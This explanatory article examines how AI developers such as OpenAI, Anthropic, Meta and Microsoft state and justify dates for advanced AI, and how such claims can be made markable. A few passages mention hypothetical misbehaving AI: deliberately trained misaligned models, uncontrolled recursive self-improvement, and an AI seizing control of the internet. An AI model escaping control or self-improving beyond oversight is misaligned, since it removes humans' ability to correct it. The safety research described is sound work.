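# How AI developers justify their claims about when advanced AI will arrive

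## What a timeline claim is and where developers make them

Companies that build artificial intelligence often say in public when they expect to have systems that match or exceed human abilities. A timeline claim is any statement that gives a date, or a rough period, by which some AI capability will exist, could exist, or should exist if the speaker's plans work out. Most are a sentence or two long, and most leave out something a reader would need to judge later whether the speaker was right.

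OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, made a well-known timeline claim on 5 July 2023 in *Introducing Superalignment*, its announcement of a new research team: "While superintelligence seems far off now, we believe it could arrive this decade." To judge it, a reader has to know what would arrive, by when, how likely that is, and who is making the claim.

The post describes what would arrive only loosely, as "AI systems much smarter than us". A footnote explains that it uses "superintelligence" rather than AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI at the human level) to mean a much higher level of capability, but the post gives no test that a system could pass or fail. The deadline is only slightly clearer. "This decade" ends with 2029, or with 2030 for people who count decades from one. *What experts make of OpenAI's efforts to tackle 'superintelligence'* (Capelouto, 2023), published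 on the day of the announcement, described the post as predicting that AI could become smarter than humans "within the next decade", which runs to the middle of 2033 and leaves out "much". The word "could" is compatible with a probability of 5% or 60%. It is also unclear whom "we" refers to. The post is on OpenAI's website but names two authors, Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who were to lead the new team, so a reader can't tell whether OpenAI as a whole held the view or mainly these two did. The post offers no evidence for the date.

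### Four kinds of statement

Much of the confusion about timeline claims comes from mistaking one kind of statement for another. A forecast is a statement of what the speaker thinks will happen, with a stated or implied probability. In March 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sent policy advice to the White House and published a summary on its website. In the summary it wrote "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge" and gave the date as late 2026 or early 2027. Powerful AI is the company's term, roughly, for systems that match or outdo Nobel Prize winners in most fields and work alone for days or weeks. "Expect" implies a probability above 50%. If no such system exists by the end of spring 2027, the forecast will have been wrong.

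A target is a date by which an organisation aims to have built something. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports "strong progress" towards its target of an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Such a system would do AI research with much less human direction than today's systems need. Some managers deliberately pick target dates they expect to miss half the time. A missed target shows that the work went slower than planned or that the plan changed, but not that anyone held a false belief.

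OpenAI's 2023 sentence on superintelligence claims only a possibility, so almost nothing can refute it. If 2030 arrives without superintelligence, OpenAI can still maintain that it could have come. Such a statement is informative only to the extent that the speaker would not have made it about something with a one-in-a-thousand chance.

In a conditional plan, the date sets what a developer needs to have ready in case the capability arrives by then. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) is an example. The paper is highly uncertain about timelines but considers it "plausible" that powerful AI systems will exist by 2030. It concludes that the safety approach should be "anytime", meaning that the company could put the protections in place quickly if it had to. Someone who thinks 2030 is unlikely can still accept the plan, because it can be worth preparing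 for an unlikely event. A critic would have to show that the chance is too small to justify preparing.

The same dates can fall into several of these categories. OpenAI first announced the March 2028 goal in an October 2025 livestream, along with the goal of building an automated research intern, a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, by September 2026. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*, chief executive Sam Altman said in the question session that "we think it is plausible", which is a claim of possibility. Altman also called the two objectives the core thrust of the company's research programme, which makes them targets. A reporter at The Information reported a "very specific prediction" by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. By September 2026 OpenAI was again writing of a "goal",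 and announcing that by its own measurements it had reached the intern goal. OpenAI has not given a probability for the March 2028 date, so anyone who wants to score it as a forecast has to supply one.

Anthropic's advice to the White House has the same problem, even though the documents date from the same week. In the submission, Anthropic (2025) anticipated that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". The web summary replaced "could" with "expect", dropped "as soon as", and ended the window at early 2027. The submission's introduction also states flatly that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", so by January 2029. The submission's two statements are broadly compatible (near-certainty by 2029, a real chance by late 2026), but the web summary commits the company to a stronger claim than either implies. Anyone quoting "Anthropic's 2027 prediction" should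 specify which document it came from.

### Who makes the claims, and in what documents

A handful of organisations make most of the claims that people quote. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind make them most often and have published the most detail. Meta joined them in 2025, when it set up a unit called Meta Superintelligence Labs. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in a letter titled *Personal Superintelligence* that "Developing superintelligence is now in sight", but he gave no date, so readers can't score the claim. Elon Musk speaks for xAI, which now belongs to his rocket company SpaceX, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). Safe Superintelligence, which Sutskever co-founded in 2024 after leaving OpenAI, is named after its goal. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, by contrast, has called the pursuit of superintelligence "absurd", according to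 Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*.

Developers make timeline claims in sources that range from casual to formal. The most casual are interviews, conference panels and livestreamed question sessions. Gizmodo collected several such remarks, apparently all from 2024 and 2025. At Davos, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei predicted systems "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. Altman told Bloomberg that AGI would "probably get developed" before the end of President Trump's term. Musk was "100%" sure that by 2030 an AI system would exceed the intelligence of all human beings combined. Essays and letters by chief executives are more considered, though they still mainly express one person's views. Posts on company websites, which announce teams and goals, are more formal, as are research papers, which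 usually have many authors and may or may not state the company's view. The most formal sources are submissions to governments and filings with securities regulators.

### Why a submission to a government weighs more

Amodei's Davos remark and Anthropic's White House submission give nearly the same years. The submission is better evidence of what the company is prepared to stand behind, though not necessarily of when advanced AI will arrive.

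The procedure is part of the reason. The White House wanted advice for a national AI plan, and the National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025) set the rules. Each institution could send only one response, of at most fifteen pages, under its own name. It had to state that the text was approved for public release and accept that the government might reuse the contents in its plan without attribution. So a company had to settle on one version, and presumably several people read it before it went out. An interviewee, by contrast, answers on the spot and can later say the phrasing was loose. Anyone can also still check the responses, because NITRD, the federal office that collected them, posted 10,068 on its website.

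There is also a legal reason, though a limited one. The U.S. Code's *Statements or entries generally* (2011) sets a penalty of up to five years in prison for anyone who knowingly and willfully makes a materially false statement in a matter before the federal government. This hardly applies to an honest forecast. If 2027 passes without powerful AI, that alone would not make the submission a lie, and a prosecutor would have to prove that Anthropic did not expect what it said it expected. The law matters more for the factual statements around the forecast, such as Anthropic's report that its tests had found "concerning improvements" in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's capacity to support parts of biological weapons development.

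A submission is also lobbying. Anthropic used this one to ask for tighter export controls on chips and for 50 additional gigawatts of power for the AI industry by 2027. Predicting that advanced AI will arrive soon strengthens the case for both requests.

Legal pressure is much stronger in securities filings, and it seems to lead companies to leave dates out. American law normally gives listed companies some protection against investors' lawsuits over forward-looking statements, provided they label the statements and add meaningful warnings. These statements include management's plans and objectives for future products, which would presumably cover a target date for an AI system. But the U.S. Code's *Application of safe harbor for forward-looking statements* excludes statements made in connection with an initial public offering, a company's first sale of shares to the public. Anthropic filed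 for one on 26 October 2026 with its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

*Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026), an Associated Press report, says that 93 of the filing's 335 pages deal with risks. One of these risks is that the company's models could develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place. As Ortutay relays it, this warning has no date. A month earlier, Amodei had warned that an AI able to direct a swarm of agents and seize control of the whole internet might be six to twelve months away. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading by a blogger who follows the industry, found that the company wanted to "sound as much as possible like a normal company" while resting its core business plan on AI that improves itself. If that reading is right, the missing date is weak evidence that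 the company has stopped believing in it, because the omission may only reflect a legal review.

### Terms that the claims depend on

AGI means AI that matches humans across most cognitive tasks, but companies define it differently, and the differences can change a predicted date by years. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Anthropic avoids the term and instead lists the properties of "powerful AI". A system could meet one standard and fail the other, for example by making discoveries at the level of a Nobel laureate while being too unreliable to run an office.

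Superintelligence is AI much more capable than the best humans in almost every field. Fortune (2025) called it "a vague term" when reporting on Meta's plans. Journalists often conflate it with AGI, as Gizmodo does, but OpenAI distinguishes the two in a 2023 footnote. The difference matters because a speaker may expect AGI in 2028 and superintelligence many years later.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, such as several thousand exam questions, with a fixed way of scoring them. This lets people compare models with each other and across years. Benchmarks measure what is easy to score, so a model that scores high may still be unable to do the job the questions come from.

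A scaling law is a formula, fitted to past training runs, that relates a model's error to the resources used to train it. A common form is L = E + A·C^(−α), where L is the model's average error when it predicts the next piece of text, C is the amount of computation used in training, E is the part of the error that more computation can't remove, and A and α are numbers estimated from data. If α is 0.05, ten times the computation shrinks the removable part of the error by about 11%, and halving that part takes about a million times the computation. The formula doesn't include dates or human abilities, so to get from a scaling law to "AGI by 2027", a forecaster must also estimate how fast computation will grow and what level of error corresponds to the capability in question. Forecasters disagree mostly about the second estimate.

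An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a given success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person needs. A system with a 50% time horizon of four hours succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a person four hours, though the system itself may need only ten minutes. OpenAI used the same idea in 2026 when it described its research intern as able to do tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, and when it sorted its researchers' requests to AI agents by the estimated time a person would need. In that data, people had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, so a quoted success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how much human help was allowed.

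Recursive self-improvement (RSI) means AI systems building better AI systems, which then do the same, with little or no human work. *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, traces the idea to the mathematician I. J. Good in 1965 and describes how the phrase spread in 2026, after Anthropic reported that Claude was writing 80% of the company's code. Many observers objected that agents which write code at an engineer's request are far from running the whole research effort. RSI would make past trends an unreliable guide to timelines. Two people who agree on every trend up to today can still differ by many years if one thinks AI will soon speed up AI research and the other expects shortages of data and computing power to hold it back.

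Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the predicted events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them occur. One result can't show whether a forecaster is well calibrated. In 2022, according to Gizmodo, a panel of experts expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and superforecasters (people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts) expected it in 2035. A Google system did it in July 2025. Both groups' predictions were too late, but assessing their calibration would require the probability they gave to 2025 and their forecasts on many more questions. Developers seldom state probabilities. Musk is an exception, but his "100%" allows no chance of being wrong.

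To judge a claim, a reader first finds out why the speaker gave a date and restates the claim so that it can turn out true or false. The reader then checks the evidence, first public trends and then what the companies report about their internal work. Next, the reader looks at the history of the claim's wording and the speaker's incentives, compares the claim with other forecasters' claims, and finally scores it.

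## How launches, funding calls and research agendas use a date

Many timeline claims appear in documents written to attract applicants to a new team, solicit grant proposals, or secure a share of the company's own money and computing power. The usual reasoning is that a powerful capability may arrive by some date, and that a related problem is unsolved and will take years to solve. On this reasoning, people have to commit staff, money or computing power now, before anyone knows whether the capability is coming.

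As in Google DeepMind's conditional plan, the date has to be near enough to make waiting risky, but it doesn't have to be likely. A reader can believe the date and still think the money requested would be badly spent.

### The Superalignment launch

OpenAI's July 2023 announcement of its Superalignment team, which said superintelligence "could arrive this decade", sets out the argument more fully than any later launch. The unsolved problem was alignment, or getting AI systems to do what people intend. At the time, developers relied on reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes the highly rated kind more common. OpenAI argued that this works only while people can tell good answers from bad ones, and that they won't be able to do so reliably with systems much smarter than themselves.

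OpenAI's goal was to "solve the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years", which meant by July 2027. Work finished then would be two and a half years early if superintelligence arrived at the end of 2029, but too late if it arrived in 2026. OpenAI didn't explain why it chose four years.

The team planned to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and then use huge amounts of computing power to multiply its work. To get there, it wanted to use AI systems to help people judge other AI systems, search automatically for bad behaviour and for signs of it inside a model, and deliberately train some misaligned models to see whether its tests detected them. The plan also implied a second timeline claim, though OpenAI didn't present it as one. To solve the problem by July 2027 with the help of an automated researcher, the company needed to have that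 researcher well before then. This is a bolder claim than that superintelligence "could" come by 2030, even though a system that is good at alignment research need not match people at everything else. OpenAI's current target for a similar system, the automated AI researcher, is March 2028.

OpenAI argued that the problem was solvable because some ideas had worked in early experiments, researchers had better ways to measure progress, and they could study much of the problem on existing models. It gave no reasons for the date. It came closest in a footnote, where it admitted to "a lot of uncertainty" about the speed of development and said that it had therefore chosen "the more difficult target", superintelligence instead of AGI. Planning for the harder case is sensible under such uncertainty, but it gives a reader no grounds for preferring "this decade" to, say, "by 2050".

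In another footnote, OpenAI wrote that solving the problem includes giving evidence and arguments that convince the machine learning and safety community. Somebody could check this in July 2027 by surveying those researchers, so the four-year goal is easier to score than the arrival date next to it.

OpenAI also committed "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to alignment, where "compute" means computing power. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* (2023) quotes Leike calling this "the largest investment in alignment ever made". The pledge was smaller than it sounds because it was a share of what OpenAI had secured by July 2023, not of what it would buy later. If the company's compute grew tenfold by 2027, the pledged amount would be 2% of the new total. OpenAI didn't say how it would spread the 20% over the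 four years.

### What became of the team and the pledge

The team lasted ten months. In December 2023 it published experiments in which a weaker AI model successfully controlled a stronger one, according to *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, an investigation for Fortune (Kahn, 2024). By then Sutskever, one of the team's two leaders, had in practice left. He had voted in November to fire Altman, and he never returned to work after the staff rebelled and Altman came back. OpenAI announced Sutskever's departure in May 2024. Leike resigned a few days later, writing that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2024). The company then disbanded the team and moved its remaining members, about 25 people, to other work. By August eight more of OpenAI's AGI safety researchers had left, including the co-founder John Schulman (Fortune, 2024).

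Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received anything close to 20%, and that OpenAI's leadership repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. One of them said that nobody had settled how to count the 20%. The pledge could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years and the bulk in the fourth. Under the last reading, OpenAI hadn't yet broken its word in May 2024, because more than three years remained. That defence became hard to maintain once the team was gone, although the company had said from the start that it expected other teams to contribute. OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

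Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported the size of the shortfall in The New Yorker in April 2026, in passages that Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI #16*. Four people who had worked on the team or closely with it said it got between 1% and 2% of the company's compute, and a researcher on the team said most of that was on the oldest machines with the worst chips. When Leike complained, Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, reportedly answered that the commitment had never been realistic. The researchers believe OpenAI kept the better hardware for profitable work, which the company disputes.

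These percentages and the pledge may not be shares of the same total. The pledge counted compute secured by July 2023, while the 1% to 2% presumably refers to what the company had at the time, which was growing. OpenAI would still have fallen short after correcting for this. If its compute had doubled during the team's ten months, 2% of the new total would be 4% of the old one, which is less than even the 5%-a-year reading of the pledge requires.

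The broken pledge is good evidence about how OpenAI treats a promise when chips are scarce, but very weak evidence about when superintelligence will arrive. It also doesn't show that OpenAI stopped believing in its date. Lawfare considered whether the company no longer needed the team because it had realised it would never build systems smart enough to be a global threat, and found this implausible. Sutskever and Leike had given up perhaps the best position anywhere for working on the problem they thought most important, which made sense only if they believed OpenAI had abandoned its support for safety work. Sutskever also went straight on to found a company devoted to superintelligence.

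As of December 2026, the four-year term has seven months left. Altman acknowledged in a June 2025 essay that the alignment problem remained unsolved, according to Farrow and Marantz. It isn't clear who at OpenAI is now accountable for the July 2027 goal. When the two reporters asked to speak to researchers working on existential safety, a company representative replied, "That's not, like, a thing", according to Tech Brew.

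### Later launches, with vaguer dates or none

In December 2023, OpenAI's Superalignment team, since disbanded, offered grants to outside researchers. *Superalignment Fast Grants* states, "We believe superintelligence could arrive within the next 10 years." That period runs to the end of 2033, three or four years past the end of the decade. OpenAI did not explain the new wording or give evidence for it.

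OpenAI ran the $10 million programme in partnership with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. Academic labs, nonprofits and individuals could get $100,000 to $2 million, and graduate students could get a one-year fellowship of $150,000, half of it as a stipend. At least half of the total came from Schmidt's side, according to a commenter on *OpenAI's Superalignment team has opened Fast Grants*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The sums were small next to a fifth of OpenAI's compute, so OpenAI had little need of the date to justify them. The date probably mattered most to applicants. OpenAI was inviting researchers who had never worked on alignment, and someone thinking of changing fields wants to know whether the problem will matter during the next stretch of their career, a decision for which 2029 and 2033 are much the same.

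Sutskever announced Safe Superintelligence on 19 June 2024 with Daniel Gross, formerly of Apple, and Daniel Levy, a colleague from OpenAI, according to Fortune (2024). The launch statement opens with "Superintelligence is within reach" and closes with "Now is the time. Join us." It contains no date and no evidence. No future year could contradict "within reach", so the phrase is even harder to score than OpenAI's "could". Whereas OpenAI wanted people to make superintelligence safe, whoever built it, Safe Superintelligence also wants them to build it, advancing capabilities "as fast as possible" while safety stays ahead. The claim that superintelligence is near is therefore partly a warning and partly a reason to think that a small new company can succeed. Outsiders have little to go on except that a former chief scientist of OpenAI staked his next job on the claim, which is some evidence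 that he believed it.

Meta's documents from the summer of 2025 are mostly about catching up. In a memo to staff on 30 June, obtained by Fortune (2025), Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence was "coming into sight". By the public letter of 30 July it was "now in sight". The memo introduced 11 researchers hired from rivals and set a target of getting Meta's next generation of models "to the frontier in the next year or so". Meta's newest models had disappointed, and the company planned to spend between $64 billion and $72 billion on data centres that year. The memo presented Meta's own position as the unsolved problem and didn't mention safety. Readers can check whether Meta met the target, but it concerns Meta's place among AI companies and is no evidence of when superintelligence will arrive.

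The July letter gives some evidence. Zuckerberg wrote that over the previous few months Meta had begun to see "glimpses of our AI systems improving themselves", and that the improvement was slow but undeniable. He gave no measurement and didn't name the systems or say what had improved, so he could have meant anything from a model tuning a few settings to one designing its successor. He also called the rest of the decade "the decisive period" for whether the technology would empower individuals or replace large parts of society, which is not a prediction of when it will arrive. Fortune thought the pitch, a personal AI in smart glasses, didn't match the scale of the investment.

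Microsoft's launch on 6 November 2025 came with measurements, though for a narrower claim. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) wanted to move on from "endlessly debating capabilities or timing" and gave no year for superintelligence in general. He did predict "medical superintelligence in the next few years", meaning expert performance across all of diagnostics plus capable planning and prediction in working clinics. His evidence was MAI-DxO, a Microsoft system that solved 85% of a set of very hard published cases on which human doctors reach about 20% at best. He added that the doctors also need to order many more expensive tests. These results strongly support the part of the prediction about diagnosis, but they are much weaker evidence for the part about clinics because the system worked on written cases from a medical journal.

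The timing of the launch had more to do with a contract than with any new capability. Microsoft's earlier deal with OpenAI had barred it from pursuing AGI on its own and capped the size of the models it could train (Fortune, 2025), and the two companies had just renegotiated that deal. Suleyman told Axios that the new team would need "a good year or two" to produce frontier models (*Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push*, 2025). He wrote that nobody he had met could give a reassuring answer on how to keep superintelligence safe, and he ended with a call for applicants. His argument doesn't need a date, because readers who already think superintelligence is near will supply one.

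The Anthropic Institute, a research group inside Anthropic, published its agenda on 7 May 2026. In it, Anthropic (2026) reported "early signs of AI contributing to speeding up" AI research and development. It gave no arrival date and no figures for the speed-up, but promised to publish more detailed information about how much its own work had accelerated. One of the agenda's open questions is how to measure the overall speed of AI research, so the early signs were presumably not based on a full measurement. Other questions include how to run a "fire drill" for an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems suddenly improve themselves very fast, and who should be able to slow one down. Outside researchers could apply for funded four-month fellowships to work on such questions.

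Anthropic's agenda compared two speeds instead of giving a date. Anthropic wrote that AI capabilities can advance in months, while regulators, insurers and builders of infrastructure take years to respond. If that is right, preparation has to start before the danger is visible, whichever year it comes. A critic can test this without taking a position on timelines, for instance by looking at how long past regulations took. The Institute's head, Jack Clark, did give a date that week. He put the chance of an AI fully training its successor by the end of 2028 at better than 60%, but as a personal prediction outside the agenda.

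OpenAI's funding calls have moved the same way. Its *Industrial Policy Grants* (2026) call, open from 12 May to 28 June, begins "As we move toward superintelligence" but gives no date and no evidence that this move is under way. More than 400 people and organisations applied. In August the company chose 14 projects to share $1 million and up to $1 million in credits for using its models, according to OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026). One project, at the Institute for Security and Technology, is to work out how to detect uncontrolled recursive self-improvement and when to escalate. OpenAI's April 2026 call for safety fellows also gives no arrival date.

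In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, which announces a $7.5 million grant to a fund created by the UK's AI Security Institute, OpenAI says only that AI "may advance very quickly". It mainly argues that outsiders should pursue ideas that would still be useful if today's dominant methods stopped scaling. This argument for spreading bets holds whether AGI is three years away or thirty. The lack of a date doesn't show that OpenAI has lost confidence in short timelines, since it was publicly aiming at March 2028 for its automated researcher at the time.

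### An early example from 1955

Researchers were already citing expected progress to ask for money in 1955. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy and colleagues (1955) sought funds for ten men to spend two months of 1956 on getting machines to use language, form abstractions, solve problems that only humans could solve and "improve themselves". They thought a "significant advance" was possible on at least one of these if a well-chosen group worked together for a summer. They based this on the conjecture that people can in principle describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. Even if true, that is no basis for estimating how long the work would take. They approached Robert Morison of the Rockefeller Foundation, who was unsure whether money would be available for such a visionary project, according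 to the Wikipedia article *Dartmouth workshop*. The meeting still took place, and Dartmouth's *The Research Conference Where AI Began* calls it the birth of the field. The proposal presented progress as an opportunity and mentioned no threat, so the risk for a funder who refused was a missed discovery, rather than the disaster that a funder risks by refusing a modern safety programme.

### What a 10% chance justifies

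A rough calculation shows how a safety programme can make sense even though the date it plans for is unlikely. Suppose superintelligence has a 10% chance of arriving within four years, and the yearly chance stays constant until it arrives. The chance that it hasn't arrived after t years is then 0.9^(t/4). Suppose also that the research needed to make it safe takes four years and is useless until finished.

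If a developer starts four years of research today, the chance that superintelligence arrives before the research is done is 10%. If the developer waits two years, the research finishes in year six and the chance rises to 1 − 0.9^1.5, or about 14.6%, so the delay adds 4.6 percentage points. Starting today doesn't reduce the original 10%, because four-year research can't help if superintelligence arrives in year three, unless partial results are useful. The benefit of starting today comes between years four and six, when the research is done but a delayed project would still be unfinished.

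Whether 4.6 points justify an early start depends on what it costs and how much harm the research would prevent. Suppose the programme costs $1 billion, in line with The New Yorker's estimate that the compute promised to Superalignment was potentially worth more than that, and that starting two years early wastes half the money because today's models differ from the ones that will matter. The early start then costs $500 million. It pays off if the finished research would prevent, on average, more than about $11 billion of harm in a world where superintelligence arrives ($500 million divided by 0.046). If the research lowers the chance of a catastrophe by only one percentage point, the catastrophe has to cost about $1.1 trillion, roughly 1% of what the world economy produces in a year. In its announcement, OpenAI raised the possibility of a much greater harm, human extinction. Someone who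 is 90% sure that superintelligence won't arrive within four years can therefore still think the programme is well worth its cost.

The weak point in the case for starting early is the assumption that research done now will work on systems that don't exist yet. If it won't, starting early doesn't help, however likely advanced AI is to arrive soon. A sceptic of the Superalignment plan would have done better to question this assumption than the "this decade" timeline. OpenAI's reasons for optimism, the early experiments and the usefulness of current models, did at least address it. Another consideration is what else $1 billion could fund.

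Another worry is that, for a large enough disaster, the argument justifies an early start at almost any probability, so it doesn't depend on the date. If the chance over four years is 1% instead of 10%, the research has to prevent about $100 billion of harm to justify starting early. At one in ten thousand, it has to prevent about $10 trillion, which is still small compared with the end of humanity. A developer who thinks the date matters should say roughly how likely that date is.

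The same 10% doesn't justify telling the public to expect superintelligence within four years, because there is a 90% chance it won't arrive by then. People who believe such a statement can lose a lot. A student might be considering a $40,000 course that will add $150,000 to her earnings, unless superintelligence arrives within four years and makes the skill worthless. With a 10% chance of that, the course is worth $95,000 to her on average after its cost (0.9 × $150,000 − $40,000). She should skip it only if the chance is above 73%. The safety programme is justified at 10% because being unprepared would do vastly more harm than preparing unnecessarily, whereas the student's two possible mistakes are much closer in size.

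A safety agenda also doesn't show that its publisher thinks the capability is likely soon. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* came close to making that inference when it reported on the Anthropic Institute, remarking that labs don't draw up fire drills for problems they think are decades away. That is probably true, but a tabletop exercise takes so little effort that a company might well run one for an event it gives a 2% chance. The agenda suggests that Anthropic doesn't regard the chance of an intelligence explosion in the next several years as negligible. Clark has separately put the probability of his own version of the event above 60%.

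## Turning a claim into a prediction that can be marked

Once it is clear what a date is for, the next step is to restate the claim so that someone can later judge whether it came true. Forecasters call this operationalising the claim. Some claims hardly need it. The blogger Jessica Taylor, who writes as jessicata, collects AI predictions every year and marks the ones that have fallen due. In one of them, Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance in 2024 that a model in OpenAI's o-series would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of a set of famous mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar reward, in 2025. McLau had named a capability, a deadline and a probability, so Taylor could simply mark the prediction "False".

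Developers' claims are rarely precise enough to mark as written. A reader first has to copy the exact words, specify the capability and the date, and translate the verb into a probability. The reader also has to decide who will judge the claim and work out what should happen before the deadline if it is right.

### How each step goes wrong

News reports often change a claim by accident. When Anthropic sent its advice to the White House in March 2025, Semafor reported that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expected powerful AI to "reach consumers as early as next year". Anthropic had written only that such systems would emerge. A company can use a model internally for months before selling it, so someone marking Semafor's version could call a correct forecast wrong. Anthropic also misquoted Amodei. Its web summary attributes the expectation to his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*,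 where he wrote only that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026" and might take much longer. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, pointed this out in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* (2025).

Vague descriptions of capabilities make predictions harder to mark than vague dates do. In 2024 Musk predicted that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year". Taylor marked this "mostly false" and added that the uneven abilities of current systems make the prediction hard to evaluate. The remedy is to list things the system must be able to do, but the list can turn out harder or easier to satisfy than the speaker intended. Even "works for days" can mean either that an AI finishes tasks that take a person days or that it runs for days without help. An AI that ran for days at many times human speed would do far more than a few days'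 worth of human work.

A sensible rule for the date is to take the latest day that a fair reader would accept, so that a miss is clear. It is easy to cheat by combining parts of different statements. Anthropic's submission and its web summary differ in both verb and date, so each needs to be marked separately. Otherwise, a critic could take only the strong verb from the summary, or a defender only the late date from the submission.

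Greenblatt reads "could" or "pretty well on track" as a substantial chance, perhaps above 25%, and "expect" as more than 50%. Other readers would choose other numbers. Since any single figure is the marker's interpretation rather than the speaker's own estimate, the safest course is to try a range and see whether the verdict changes.

Whoever marks a prediction needs access to the evidence and, ideally, no stake in the answer. For claims about a company's internal work, a judge rarely meets both conditions. Employees can see how much of the research AI does, but their employer benefits if the answer is impressive. Outside reviewers partly solve this problem. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that deals with automated research. It cited its earlier work on how hard it is to get calibrated answers from staff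 surveys, and objected that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

Finally, a forecast that nobody can mark until the deadline is of little use for planning. If powerful AI is coming in early 2027, governments would like to know in 2026. So the marker identifies milestones that should come before the predicted event. These milestones depend on assumptions about how progress goes, and a speaker who expects a sudden breakthrough can reject all of them, so it is better for the speaker to supply them.

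### Powerful AI by early 2027

Anthropic's forecast to the White House is still unresolved, and Greenblatt has done more than anyone to make it possible to mark. He started with the definition of powerful AI in Amodei's essay, which Amodei summarizes as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Under this definition, the AI is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, so it can prove unsolved theorems, write extremely good novels and build difficult codebases from scratch. It can do anything a person can do remotely through a computer, and more skillfully than the most capable humans. It takes on tasks lasting hours, days or weeks and asks for clarification when it needs to, as a smart employee would. The computers that trained it can run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.

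Anthropic repeated that phrase in its submission, along with most of the list, but left out the millions of copies and the speed. This gives a lenient marker some room. A commenter on jessicata's list argued that Anthropic was claiming only that AI could do what a laureate does in hours, days or perhaps weeks, whereas discoveries that win Nobel Prizes take years. Greenblatt reads the claim more strictly, partly because so many fast copies ought to be able to take over whole areas of work. He concluded that powerful AI should be able to automate:

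- AI research and development, fully or almost fully, so that the field would advance without human help at least about as fast as it does with human labour;
- the scientific research and development that people can do remotely, at most companies and laboratories in most relevant fields, though not at all of them at once;
- the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely, with enough computing power to take over perhaps a quarter or more of such work in America.

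If AI systems obviously can't do any of this by the start of July 2027, Greenblatt will count the forecast as clearly falsified. He would read "early 2027" as the first third of the year, but added two months to be charitable. He thinks the automation of AI research is the part Anthropic predicted most plainly, and that people inside an AI company should be able to judge fairly easily whether it has happened. However, he wrote the tests himself and asked for corrections if he had misread Anthropic's claim.

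Greenblatt took Anthropic's probability to be about 50%, as a compromise between the company's stronger and weaker statements. His own estimate in November 2025 was 6%. Suppose a reader trusts Anthropic and Greenblatt equally at the start. If powerful AI hasn't arrived by July 2027, the odds shift in Greenblatt's favour by a factor of only 1.9, because he gave that result 94% and Anthropic gave it 50%. If it has arrived, the odds shift towards Anthropic by a factor of about 8 (50% against 6%). One miss would therefore be weak evidence that the company forecasts badly, and most of what a reader can learn has to come from the milestones along the way.

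### Why Greenblatt gave it 6%

Greenblatt's main reason was that the forecast required much faster progress than the trend in time horizons, which pointed to AI completing software tasks that take people about 16 hours, with a 50% success rate, by the end of 2026. He also thought that this trend overstated AI's abilities. The test tasks are tidier than the work inside an AI company, and the people whose times are used for comparison are good engineers but not the best. To replace a whole engineering staff, AI has to beat the best people at the hardest tasks, and he expected the last few missing skills to take disproportionate effort.

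Greenblatt estimated that if AI made a company's engineers effectively ten times faster, AI progress as a whole would speed up by only about 70%, because it also depends on other things, such as computing power for experiments. He thought powerful AI might arrive one to four years after engineering was fully automated. A breakthrough could shorten that gap, but by his count, breakthroughs large enough to break the trend in software engineering happen about once a decade.

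He had some sympathy with one counterargument. In the eighteen months to late 2025, AI systems had gone from barely being able to do software engineering on their own to being decent at many kinds of it. Every concrete benchmark looked likely to fall within a year or two, and the time-horizon trend he relied on was young and perhaps a product of selective attention. This persuaded him to give a roughly 15% chance that AI would make engineers more than ten times faster by the end of 2026. But he thought that even if AI had fully automated engineering by then, powerful AI in early 2027 would still be less likely than not. So the disagreement with Anthropic is mostly about whether, once AI is very good at engineering, everything else follows within months or is held up by judgement, experiments and other bottlenecks.

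### The milestones for 2026

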